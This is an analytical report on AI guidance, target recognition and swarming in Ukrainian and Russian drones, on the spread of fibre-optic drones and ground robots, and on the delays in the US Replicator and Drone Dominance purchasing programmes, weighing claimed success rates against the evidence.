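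People still do most of the preparation for missions. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, reportedly accounts for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One of its operators told CSIS that he receives a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission, written by analysts he doesn't know. In early 2025 the drone could fly parts of the route by itself, but a human mostly steered the final approach.

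FPV drones fly too low for satellite pictures to be much help. Some instead have a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction when the signal drops, until the pilot regains control on the far side of the jamming.

Russia has meanwhile added operators to drones that used to fly without them. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) describes Shahed-type drones with cameras and modems that let a person pick targets from live video, avoid decoys and change course. *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) reports that Russian strikes behind the front intensified in January 2026, mainly after developers began adding Starlink satellite terminals to drones. Shaheds could already reach a fixed point on their own, so Russia must have thought human judgement was worth the extra equipment.

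### Recognising a target and flying into it

Terminal guidance software steers a drone through the last part of its attack. On a drone fitted with a module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company founded in 2023, the pilot flies until the target appears on the video screen and then flips a switch. One program then tracks the target while another flies the drone. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that the software takes over for the last 500 metres. The pilot can still adjust the aim while the radio link works, and the drone continues the attack if the link fails.

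Simple versions of the software follow a patch of pixels, much as a camera's autofocus does, and the patch can drift off the target as the drone gets closer. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that his company's module traces the outline of a vehicle and aims for its middle. The Russian Molniya uses a simple version. According to CSIS's study of Russia, every mass-produced Molniya has a homing system that follows contrast and movement but can't classify what it follows. That is enough for terminal guidance because the operator has already decided what the object is.

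Target recognition is harder, because the software must find the object and label it. Developers train it on large sets of labelled images. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, offered allies access to millions of these images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Insider's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к боевым данным* (2026). CSIS says the average range of recognition in combat has risen from 300 metres to about a kilometre. But a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and called the technology "raw". Better cameras may explain the difference, but they cost more, which is a drawback on a single-use drone.

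Mistakes are common. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 lock on to an armoured vehicle, then turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Steckler reports that the best detection models small enough to run on such devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and have trouble telling a working vehicle from a wreck or a soldier from a civilian. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, said in December 2026 that automatic recognition still made a significant number of errors, although Russia was using AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia and Gerans against Kyiv (UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026)).

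Such errors matter more the longer a drone flies on its own. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a fault during a solo flight of 200 kilometres could cause a drone to attack friendly troops or civilians. DroneXL reported in July 2026 that Ukraine leaves target selection for long-range strikes to people because those drones spend hours over civilian areas.

The Fourth Law has also automated bombing. The pilot marks a target, and the module calculates when to release the munition, allowing for wind, speed and height. It then returns control to the pilot, who can fly the drone home and use it again. This is still terminal guidance, since a person has chosen the target.

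### Bringing down other drones

An interceptor has to hit something that moves in three dimensions at high speed. Azhnyuk considers steering into a Shahed harder than detecting and tracking it, because control gets harder with speed and height, and the Shahed leaves turbulent air behind it.

The Fourth Law's module for interceptors, on sale since 2025, automates only the easier part of the job, recognising the target. It outlines a Shahed in the thermal image at 50 to 1,000 metres, depending on the weather, while the pilot steers and decides when to attack. The company claims about 80 per cent recognition accuracy, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. That may help a pilot who briefly loses sight of the target, but the figure doesn't measure how many Shaheds are intercepted.

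Another interceptor, the P1-Sun Long, does steer itself at the end of its flight, using software trained on more than 10,000 videos of earlier interceptions. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Drone AI Terminal Guidance* (2026) claims that it destroys Shaheds nearly every time, but gives no source. National figures can't confirm this because they cover all of Ukraine's air defence, not just the guided interceptors. In one large attack in April 2026, for example, Ukrainian defences stopped 636 drones while 20 hit their targets, a success rate of 97 per cent, according to Info.sk's *Fedorov ohlásil revolúciu vo vojne* (2026).

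### Flying in groups

Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for the Ukrainian armed forces, defines a swarm as a group of drones that software coordinates to strike a target without an operator's involvement. He told Rozouvan in July 2026 (*Still significant limits on UAV swarms*) that Russia had not achieved this and that swarming software existed but was "not combat proven". Russia launches hundreds of long-range drones at once, but after flying 200 kilometres they arrive at different times.

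The V2U is the best evidence against him. In May 2025 a Ukrainian radio warfare expert observed six of them flying together with wings of different colours, apparently so that they could recognise one another. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in groups of two to six. CSIS describes groups of six or seven that take evasive action when air defences shoot one down, then regroup. But CSIS infers the use of wing markings from images, and nobody outside Russia has shown how the drones divide up targets, if they do.

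The evidence that a single V2U can operate alone is stronger. Ukrainian specialists found mobile network modems in drones they examined in June and July 2025, so an operator could have been in contact with those. Drones recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have steered them after launch, but they did carry a computer able to run recognition software.

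The most striking incident came before that change, in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. CSIS treats this as autonomous group behaviour. But if drones from June and July still had modems, those in May probably did too, and a person may have redirected them.

Steckler wrote in August 2026 that all unmanned systems still needed at least one human pilot, and often a crew. If CSIS is right about the later V2Us, they are an exception, but the claim holds for nearly everything else in the air. At 30 to 50 launches a day, Russia would use about 900 to 1,500 V2Us a month, less than 1 per cent of the number of FPV drones it makes.

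Other claims of collective flight have less evidence behind them. The Russian company Kronshtadt promoted swarm control from 2021, but CSIS found no evidence of its use in combat. In May 2025 a Ukrainian start-up announced a "mother drone" that could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and find targets by itself. The Institute for the Study of War considered its real autonomy unclear, and carrying two drones is not the same as coordinating them. The Fourth Law, which hopes to sell swarms, says people overuse the word "swarm" for basic coordination or for drones that merely recognise one another.

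### A cable instead of software

Both armies also got around jamming without AI, by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable. Armies have steered weapons by wire for decades. The cable leaves no radio signal to jam and gives the pilot a sharp picture with almost no delay. The pilot can sit in a bunker and fly the drone behind hills or into buildings. These drones cost more than radio-controlled ones, need a bigger battery, are less agile and carry a smaller warhead.

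Fibre-optic drones spread faster than AI-guided ones. Russia went from its first fibre-optic drones at the front to large numbers of them in well under a year. The Institute for the Study of War dates the push for machine vision in both Russia and Ukraine to at least mid-2023. In June 2025, it judged that neither army had used AI drones at scale and that both had turned to fibre-optic drones after trouble with the AI software.

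Simplicity probably explains most of the difference. A firm that adds a cable to an FPV drone doesn't need training images, a better camera or software that can cope with smoke and decoys, because an experienced pilot can fly it to the target.

No source gives the share of drones controlled by fibre-optic cable. These drones made up more than a third of the new models that Ukraine approved in the first nine months of 2026. That suggests a large market, but the number of models doesn't show how many of each the army buys.

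The balance may be shifting back from fibre to AI. 24tv.ua's *Украинский FPV-дрон с ИИ научился проводить атаки* (2026) reports that more and more Ukrainian companies now fit AI modules, whereas they used to rely mainly on fibre to counter jamming. The rising price of optical fibre may be one reason. CSIS adds that with software the Molniya doesn't have to carry a cable, which leaves more capacity for explosives and range.

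The success of fibre-optic drones weakens the argument that urgent demand leads to autonomous robots. Soldiers wanted drones that jamming couldn't stop, and for about two years fibre-optic drones, which a pilot controls all the way to the target, met that need better than autonomous ones.

### Reaching, hitting and destroying

Published success rates often leave unclear whether they count drones that reached their target, hit it or destroyed it.

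| Claim | What it seems to measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15% for most FPV missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Mission success, not defined | Frontline operators, in CSIS |
| 10–20% rises to 70–80% with guidance software | Reaching the target and hitting it somewhere | Interviews with soldiers and firms, in CSIS |
| 20% rises to 80% with The Fourth Law's module | Hitting | Preliminary data from brigades, in DroneXL |
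| Two to four times as many successful missions with the same module | Mission success, not defined | The manufacturer, in Ukraine's Arms Monitor |
| 20–40% of FPV strikes | Destroying | Implied by an estimate in OSW |

No independent trial supports any of these numbers. CSIS says that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the range it reports, but they may have been repeating one another, and some of them sell the software. The manufacturer's claims of a twofold to fourfold improvement are also hard to use, because from a baseline of 20 per cent they imply anything from 40 to 80 per cent.

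Field results are more modest. РБК-Украина, relaying a Le Monde report from November 2025, describes a unit whose first ten launches with the module all hit. The 412th Nemesis brigade then bought 100 modules, and one of its pilots said that about half of his 20 launches had succeeded. With so few launches, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. Even so, a rate of 50 per cent would be a large improvement on the 10 to 15 per cent that operators gave CSIS for ordinary missions.

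The benefit of terminal guidance depends on where the jammers are, because it can only help a drone that gets close enough for the pilot to lock on to a target. If jamming near the front line brought down 40 of every 100 drones soon after launch, even perfect guidance could not lift the success rate above 60 per cent. CSIS's success rate of 70 to 80 per cent therefore requires most losses to happen in the last few hundred metres. The head of a Ukrainian drone company said in the summer of 2024 that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line rather than near targets, which made it hard to keep contact with a drone after launch. A cruise mode can carry some drones through such a zone, but not all.

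OSW reports that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024. The 2024 figure can't be a share of all launches if jamming stopped up to three quarters of drones that year. It may be the hit rate among drones that got past the jamming. If 25 per cent got past and 70 per cent of those hit, about 17 per cent of launches succeeded, which is within CSIS's range for drones without guidance software.

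Destroying a target is harder than hitting it. OSW estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of drones fail to destroy their target, which means 2.5 to 5 drones per target if the estimate covers every launch. If it covers only drones that hit, the 17 per cent hit rate above implies 14 to 29 launches for each target destroyed. CSIS suggests eight or nine drones per target without the software and one or two with it, but doesn't say whether the target must be destroyed.

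Guidance software may make a hit less destructive. CSIS says the software aims for a "reasonable" radius, so a drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where its armour is thin. A good pilot with a clear picture can choose that spot. With the software, more drones would reach their targets, but each hit would be less likely to destroy a tank. The loss of precision would matter much less against a lorry or a trench.

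### How many drones carry the software?

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it contracted that year. In 2025 Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that thousands of his company's modules were at the front. The army received 3 million FPV drones that year, so even 30,000 modules would have been enough for only 1 per cent of them. DroneXL's claim that last-stretch guidance was standard across the Ukrainian FPV fleet by October 2025 is therefore hard to believe. In September 2025 Azhnyuk said he expected most frontline drones to have such systems within six to nine months.

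That forecast seems to have been too optimistic. About 20 brigades used the module in November 2025, and by October 2026 dozens of units were flying The Fourth Law's own guided drone, according to NPR. If that means 40 units, each using the 2,500 FPV drones a month that OSW says a brigade needs, they would use 100,000 a month, about a quarter of the roughly 400,000 FPV drones a month that the state was contracting for in 2026. The module's share would then be about 25 per cent if all of those units' drones had it, and 2.5 per cent if one in ten did. Other companies sell similar systems, so the total for all firms is higher. A share between 3 and 25 per cent fits the evidence, and the lower half of that range seems more likely, because units have described ordering 30 or 100 modules at a time.

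The price of the module can't explain why the share is so low. Steckler gives $300 per drone, but Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists that price for the interceptor module. The FPV version costs $50 to $100 according to CSIS, and about $70 according to the Kyiv Independent. At $70, the module adds 17.5 per cent to the cost of a $400 drone, so it pays for itself if it raises the success rate from 20 to 23.5 per cent. Even at $300, a rise to 35 per cent would be enough. Fitting all 3 million FPV drones of 2025 would have cost $210 million at $70 each.

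If the module quadrupled hits, the cost of a hit would fall from $2,000 to less than $600, and the army would have good reason to fit it to all its drones. The slow spread suggests that many units doubt the claims or can't get modules that work. Bad experiences with the cheap do-it-yourself kits of 2024 may have made them cautious. Approval also took time. TAF, one of the largest manufacturers, makes an FPV drone with The Fourth Law's module, but it became available through the state's purchasing platforms only in July 2026.

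Russia has gone further with one model, the Molniya-2. All of the roughly 2,200 it launched in September 2025 had basic terminal guidance, but that total was equal to only about 1 per cent of the number of FPV drones Russia was probably making each month.

The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that the AI revolution had not yet arrived. That judgment needs updating for terminal guidance, which both countries now mass-produce, but it still holds for drones that choose their own targets, apart from the V2U. LB.ua reported in October 2026 that the use of AI drones was growing and that jamming might be losing its effect. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

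### How many pilots does it take?

Flying an FPV drone takes practice, because the pilot controls its tilt, rotation and power by hand, while a Mavic steadies itself. The success rates that operators gave CSIS imply that a highly skilled pilot succeeds roughly three times as often as an ordinary one.

Neither army publishes how many pilots it has, but Ukraine's number can be roughly estimated. Its 3 million FPV drones in 2025 came to about 8,200 a day. If each pilot flew five to ten a day, 800 to 1,600 pilots would have been enough on any given day. Allowing for rest, training and quiet sectors might triple that to between 2,500 and 5,000. These assumptions are guesses, but OSW's figures give a similar estimate. According to Ukrainian military sources, about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front. At four kilometres per group, a 1,200-kilometre front would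 need 3,600 operators on duty at a time.

A few thousand pilots can use up millions of drones because the drones are expendable and each pilot can fly many of them, one after another. The main shortage is of good pilots. Each pilot can fly only one FPV drone at a time, which also limits how many drones can attack at once. Pavlenko says Russian forces struggle to target an area at long range with more than ten piloted drones at the same time.

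So far both countries have mostly trained more people. УНН reported in December 2024 that the number of drone crews in the Ukrainian army had grown sevenfold in a year, faster than FPV drone production. In Russia, the volunteer network Project Archangel runs courses of two to three months in about 20 cities and has trained thousands. The Russian state expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, including those in civilian jobs.

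Terminal guidance reduces the skill a pilot needs at the hardest moment. CSIS says soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day, though someone still has to fly the drone to the target area. Terminal guidance could also let each pilot deal with at least four times as many targets, if a target takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Drones don't have to select their own targets to achieve this gain, which would be large even if the true improvement were half of what CSIS reports.

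Remote control also keeps pilots safer and could let them spend less time waiting for a target, because they don't have to stay on one part of the front. In April 2026 Fedorov said that Ukraine had confirmed interceptions by pilots hundreds or even thousands of kilometres away.

The Fourth Law, which has an incentive to promise more, expects AI to reduce operators' workload over the next two to three years but not replace them. It thinks drones may carry out some standard missions by themselves in five to ten years.

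## Have ground robots spread as fast as flying ones?

Ground robots have spread quickly, but more slowly than FPV drones did when those were equally rare. Zadorozhnyy reports that Ukraine's armed forces received nearly 15,000 ground robots in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. Ukrainian FPV drone output had earlier risen from a few thousand to about 300,000 in one year.

The comparison matters because ground robots work more like civilian robots than FPV drones do. An FPV drone carries a small explosive through open air on a single flight, while a ground robot hauls hundreds of kilograms over mud and rubble and has to return in working condition. Like a robot on a farm or building site, it needs recharging, repairs and spare parts.

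### How many has Ukraine received?

The growth rate depends on how many ground robots Ukraine received in 2024, which is disputed. If deliveries tripled from 2024, that year's total was about 5,000. *Networked for War*, from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, gives 2,000, which makes the increase 7.5-fold.

The value of production gives a rough check on the 2024 counts. *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, estimates that Ukraine made $252 million worth of ground robots in 2025, almost six times the 2024 value. That comes to about $17,000 for each robot delivered. At that price, Ukraine would have made about 2,500 robots in 2024, which favours the lower count. The higher count could still be right if early robots were simpler and cost half as much.

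Zelensky's goal for 2026 is 50,000 ground robots. Howard Altman's *Inside The Effort To Build Ukraine’s Ground Robot Arsenal* (2026) reports that Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, said in May that he was fairly confident of reaching it. Orders have lagged behind that goal. Fedorov had announced 25,000 robots for the first half of the year, according to the Greek news site Newsit. By July, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had contracts for just over 22,000 and said only that "thousands" had arrived, according to Censor.NET's *Since beginning of year, more than 22,000 ground-based robotic systems* (2026). The ministry's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) still gave the same contract figure in late August. Reaching 50,000 would have required the ministry to more than double its orders, and factories to fill them, in about four months.

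| What grew | Period | Multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robots delivered (Zadorozhnyy) | 2024 to 2025 | 3 | 8 months |
| Ground robots delivered (Modern War Institute) | 2024 to 2025 | 7.5 | 4 months |
| Value of ground robots made (KSE Institute) | 2024 to 2025 | 5.9 | 5 months |
| Ground robots, if Ukraine reaches 50,000 | 2025 to 2026 | 3.3 | 7 months |
| FPV output | 2022 to 2023 | 60–100 | 2 months |
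| FPV output | 2023 to 2024 | 5.7 | 5 months |

Counting machines slightly understates the growth of ground robots, because each costs as much as about 40 FPV drones. The $252 million spent on ground robots in 2025 would have bought 630,000 FPV drones at $400 each. Ukraine's FPV production passed that level between 2023 and 2024, so by value ground robots are roughly a year and a half behind FPV drones. Their planned growth for 2026 is also slower than FPV growth was in 2024.

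KSE Institute attributes the late start to the lack of ready-made parts, software and training courses, all of which flying drones had from the beginning. Armies also wanted flying drones more and knew better what to expect from them. Borys Derzhak, a co-founder of the Ukrainian maker RoverTech, told 24tv.ua that his company began as a two-car repair garage and grew on loans of millions of hryvnias. It now considers 5,000 robots a year a realistic target, while one FPV factory can assemble that many drones in about two weeks.

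The number of makers has grown faster than the number of robots each one builds. KSE Institute counts more than 50 companies in the market in 2025, a few of which earn most of the revenue. Hrytseniuk counted 280 companies and 550 models in May 2026, probably including many that had sold very little. The state is now trying to limit both the variety of models and the concentration of sales among a few makers. In August 2026 it opened its first tender for ground robots built to the ministry's specifications, and no maker can win more than half of any class (Mukhina 2026, *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications*).

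Russia seems to have fewer ground robots than Ukraine, though nobody has a good count. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213 in late November. The 4,000 figure may include robots that Ukrainian crews hit but did not destroy, or hit more than once.

### What the robots do

Ukrainian units recorded 2,931 ground-robot missions in November 2025, according to Kabachynskyi (2026), in *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month*. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that the ministry counted 7,511 in January 2026 and 31,398 in October. Between those two months, the monthly number of missions doubled about every four months.

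At least until May, most of that growth came from new users. The number of units with ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026). Units therefore averaged 64 missions each in January and 61 in May. Better record-keeping may explain some of the earlier rise, because soldiers often used robots without officially recording it in 2025, and units now earn points for the missions they log.

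Supply is the main job of Ukraine's ground robots. A Land Forces spokesman cited by KSE Institute said that 47 per cent of missions were supply and evacuation, 25 per cent engineering and 12 per cent combat, and the rest were reconnaissance and other tasks. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the heaviest users, about 95 per cent of tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. Tencore, a manufacturer that has delivered more than 4,000 robots, also says that very few of them are used in combat (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*).

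The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots moved 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. At 200 kilograms a trip, 300 tons would take about 1,500 trips, or a fifth of all the missions Ukraine recorded that month. A few experienced brigades may therefore account for much of the national total.

Evacuation can use up many robots. One badly wounded Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days at a position near Russian troops. Mines, FPV drones and gunfire destroyed six robots on their way to him. The seventh covered 64 kilometres with a damaged wheel and brought him back alive.

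Engineering robots dig trenches, clear mines, and lay them more precisely than flying drones can. RoverTech's Zmiy clears 7,000 square metres a day. Other robots carry explosives on one-way missions, and one destroyed a bridge with 55 kilograms.

### Prices and losses

Most ground robots cost between $7,000 and $20,000. Derzhak puts the price of expendable ones at $7,000 to $12,000, and of his own company's robots, which have protection and every kind of radio link, at $20,000. Military units that bought through the DOT-Chain marketplace paid an average of 474,000 hryvnias, or about $11,000, per robot.

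How long a robot lasts depends mostly on the route. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that one TerMIT, a Tencore model, made 18 trips in a month, and quotes an officer who said that in some conditions four robots in five never arrive. In November 2025 an officer in the 7th Corps said that one in three reached the besieged city of Pokrovsk, according to the BBC's *In Ukraine's 'kill-zone', robots are a lifeline to troops*. If the army lost every robot that failed to arrive, it lost two for each successful delivery to Pokrovsk, worth about $22,000 at the marketplace price, not counting losses on the way back.

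*Ground robots*, a page on the personal website jdinkla, gives the only average for how long a robot lasts, seven to eight missions, but names no source. Ukraine recorded about 112,000 supply and evacuation missions from January to August 2026, according to Internetua, a Ukrainian news site. At 7.5 missions each, that would have used up about 15,000 robots, as many as the army received in all of 2025. This is possible only if most new robots replaced losses instead of enlarging the fleet.

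Tencore's chief executive said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day, or 60 to 150 a month. An average unit completed 64 missions in January, so that brigade was either much busier than most or losing robots on a large share of its trips. RoverTech wants its machines to survive about 200 missions, far more than robots survive in any of these reports.

### What slows them down

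Many ground robots get stuck or overturn on rough ground without being hit by the enemy. Tanks and other heavy vehicles leave ruts deep enough to trap a small robot. The engineer Oleksandr Kostur told 24tv.ua that a robot should therefore have 200 millimetres of ground clearance and be able to climb a 350-millimetre step. Many Ukrainian models have wheels fixed rigidly to the frame, which makes them cheap and easy to repair but more likely to tip over. Kostur estimates that a robot that gets stuck or overturns is lost about 70 per cent of the time.

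Their slowness adds to the danger. Many drive at 6 to 10 kilometres an hour, so a 15-kilometre supply route takes one and a half to two and a half hours each way, with Russian drones overhead. Armour would help, but it adds weight, heat and cost. Batteries also limit how often a robot can go out. One model's manual lists a range of 20 kilometres per charge, but deep mud and snow cut that sharply. The crew in Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* says that charging the robot after a one-way trip can take six to eight hours.

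Radio works poorly at ground level, where hills, ditches and buildings block the signal. Many early robots had a control range of 2 to 5 kilometres, while supply routes now run 15 to 20. Crews switch between radio, relay drones and Starlink satellite terminals, but Starlink often cannot carry a clear video stream, and Russia has been jamming it with dedicated equipment since mid-2026. Losing the link can strand a robot on an open road. Fibre-optic cable solved the jamming problem for many FPV drones, but it rarely suits ground robots because, according to Hrytseniuk, they have to drive back as well as out.

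Robots that return need a lot of maintenance. Vibration loosens bolts and damages electronics, so crews inspect each machine after every trip. Brigades run workshops where 10 to 12 people repair ground robots and flying drones. When a robot breaks down or sinks into mud, soldiers sometimes walk several kilometres under drone attack to recover it, although robots are meant to spare them such trips.

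People also do most of the loading and unloading for today's supply robots, often in the open. KSE Institute calls these the most dangerous moments for the crews and wants robots to take over more of the work.

Each additional robot usually needs its own operator, and supply missions also need a reconnaissance drone with its own pilot. The TerMIT that made 18 trips drove for 88.5 hours, or about five hours a trip. At that rate, October's missions took roughly 157,000 hours of driving, which would occupy about 630 operators a day on eight-hour shifts, plus the drone pilots. The army can staff this, since about 4,000 soldiers were on state training courses in early 2026.

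Software has taken over little of this work from operators. The head of Ark Robotics estimates that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. He sells autonomy software, so he has a reason to stress how much is missing, but the state's August tender also suggests that robots still rely on operators, because its specifications require remote control and live video.

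Officers disagree about how far robots reduce the number of soldiers needed. Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion said in 2025 that they had so far reduced the risk to soldiers but not their number, according to the Finnish report *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää* in Verkkouutiset. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, argues that units using robots heavily could need up to 30 per cent fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026. Robots clearly replace a lot of carrying, as the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots moved 200 tonnes in one month, which would take 10,000 soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each. But some of the soldiers freed from carrying now drive, escort and repair the robots.

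### Holding a position without infantry

Kirichenko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* that a single robot with a heavy machine gun held a frontline position for 45 days in late 2025. Mykola Zinkevych of the 3rd Army Corps said no soldiers were at the position. A commander confirmed the report to the Kyiv Post, which says the robot weighs 500 to 600 kilograms and has thermal cameras and a Starlink receiver.

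People still controlled the robot remotely, and they serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours, or about 22 times over the 45 days. No infantry were at the position, and the accounts don't explain whether soldiers went out to the robot each time or it drove back. If it drove back, the position was empty unless another robot took its place. The accounts come from Ukrainian officers, who have reason to present the operation as a success.

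It is also unclear how much the gun did by itself. Hrytseniuk says all the armed turrets Ukraine uses have some AI, which recognises and tracks targets and recommends an action to the operator. But he said yes when Altman asked whether turrets that shoot at drones open fire on their own.

In April 2026, Zelensky said that flying drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry and that the Russian soldiers there had surrendered. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone* describes how an operator can use a robot's loudspeaker to tell soldiers to surrender, after which Ukrainian troops move in to detain them.

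## Can countries that are not at war copy this?

The United States has tried twice to buy cheap drones in large numbers, and both programmes fell behind schedule. Replicator aimed to field thousands of drones by August 2025 but delivered hundreds. Drone Dominance had delivered 13,440 FPV drones by late August 2026, fewer than Ukraine's forces received every two days in 2025. Being at peace may be one reason for the delays. Others may be that US law bars the Chinese parts that Ukrainian firms rely on, and that the United States has spent far less than Ukraine.

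### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator in August 2023. She wanted drones cheap enough to lose in battle, to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The goal was "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems by August 2025 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024). *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), by Hicks and her former speechwriter Sherman, puts the cost at about $1 billion over two years.

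Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the military had received hundreds of systems by Replicator's deadline. The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, according to The Washington Times (2025). T.S. Allen, who ran the programme's first stage, said that thousands more were on contract and still in production when he left in mid-2025. Aviation Today (2025) reports that he called the result "sort of, mission accomplished". Hicks and Sherman, who left the Pentagon in January 2025, say they don't know whether the programme met its goal. If Allen is right, Replicator was late but not a complete failure.

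A shortage of money doesn't explain the delay well. Steckler writes in his Carnegie study of military AI that most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each. A senator put Replicator's spending at $500 million by April 2025, enough for about 5,000 Switchblades, though some of the money went to software and other machines.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy held it back. Hicks gave it no budget of its own, so the money came through the armed services, which insisted on using their existing types of contract. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and two offices managed the Switchblade purchase. Hicks and Sherman put more of the blame on Congress, which passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025.

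They contrast this with the mine-resistant vehicles that the Pentagon bought by the tens of thousands for Iraq and Afghanistan. The programme had steady support from the defence secretary and an almost unlimited budget, and it used proven technology that companies already sold. Neither war threatened the survival of the United States, so the programme shows that a government can move quickly without being invaded. But the Pentagon did so only after roadside bombs had killed many soldiers. Steckler says years of delay in supplying the vehicles led to hundreds of deaths.

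### Drone Dominance

The Pentagon started its Drone Dominance program in December 2025 with a budget of about $1.1 billion. It plans to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027, mostly one-way attack models, in four phases about six months apart. Each phase begins with a competition, called a Gauntlet, in which military operators fly the rival drones. Companies that rank higher receive larger orders. The Pentagon planned to increase orders from 30,000 drones in the first phase to 150,000 in a later one, while lowering the target price per drone from $5,000 to about $3,000, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands*.

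Orders in the first phase reached 20,000 drones, short of the announced 30,000. The 30,000 was probably a plan that officials later described as an order. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) attributes the gap to one winning company that had not yet received its contract. That can explain only part of it, because contracts ranged from 1,500 to 3,000 drones per company, according to Roblin's *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026).

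Companies were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. After more than five months they had delivered 60 per cent, and only three of the eleven had finished. Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of motors, batteries, chips, sensors and other parts that meet US rules. The officials who designed the programme expected this and hoped that large orders would push American suppliers to expand.

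Drones performed better in the second phase, in late summer 2026. All 11 models tested at long range flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of those in the first phase had reached 10, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). Qualifying rounds had removed weaker entrants first, so some of the gain may be due to selection rather than better models. The Pentagon plans to order about 60,000 drones from the winners. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reports orders of 14,000 from the Californian company Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded.

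| Stage | Drones | Kind of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 30,000 | Announced | MeriTalk |
| Phase 1, early June 2026 | 20,000 | Ordered | Tech Times |
| Phase 1, 25 August 2026 | 22,320 | Ordered | Roblin |
| Phase 1, 25 August 2026 | 13,440 | Delivered | Roblin |
| Phase 2 | About 60,000 | Planned order | Harper |
| All four phases, by 2027 | Over 200,000 | Planned total | Harper |

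If the Pentagon places the full second order, its orders will have grown 2.7-fold in about six months, doubling about every four months. That is about as fast as Ukraine's FPV output grew on average from 2022 to 2025. But deliveries to the Pentagon have not kept up with its orders.

An estimate of unclear origin puts American output at about 100,000 combat drones a year. Deliveries under the first phase ran at roughly 30,000 a year, so the estimate must either include many drones sold under other contracts or refer to capacity rather than actual output. Ukraine passed even that level in 2023.

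### What an American drone costs

By late 2026 the Pentagon was probably still paying about $5,000 per drone. Tech Times reported that the second phase would bring at least $300 million in orders, which comes to $5,000 each for 60,000 drones. Neros has won roughly $100 million in orders, according to Military Times. If that covers the 14,000 drones in its latest order and the 4,400 the Pentagon ordered earlier, the average is about $5,400. Officials say the second batch is cheaper than the first but have given no figures.

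A Ukrainian drone of the same size costs about $360, or $430 with a guidance module, so the American price is about twelve times as high. Steckler quotes a manufacturer who says that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because of the ban on Chinese parts. That is an exaggeration, since a $400 drone would then cost $40,000.

Wages explain little of the difference in cost between Ukrainian and American drones. Steckler puts factory pay at about $500 a month in Ukraine and over $5,000 in the United States, or roughly $3 and $30 an hour. If a drone takes three to eight hours to assemble, American labour adds at most about $215. Parts matter more, because a set of flight and speed controllers that meets US rules costs about 2.6 times as much as a Chinese set. If every part cost 2.6 times as much, the $430 drone would cost about $1,100.

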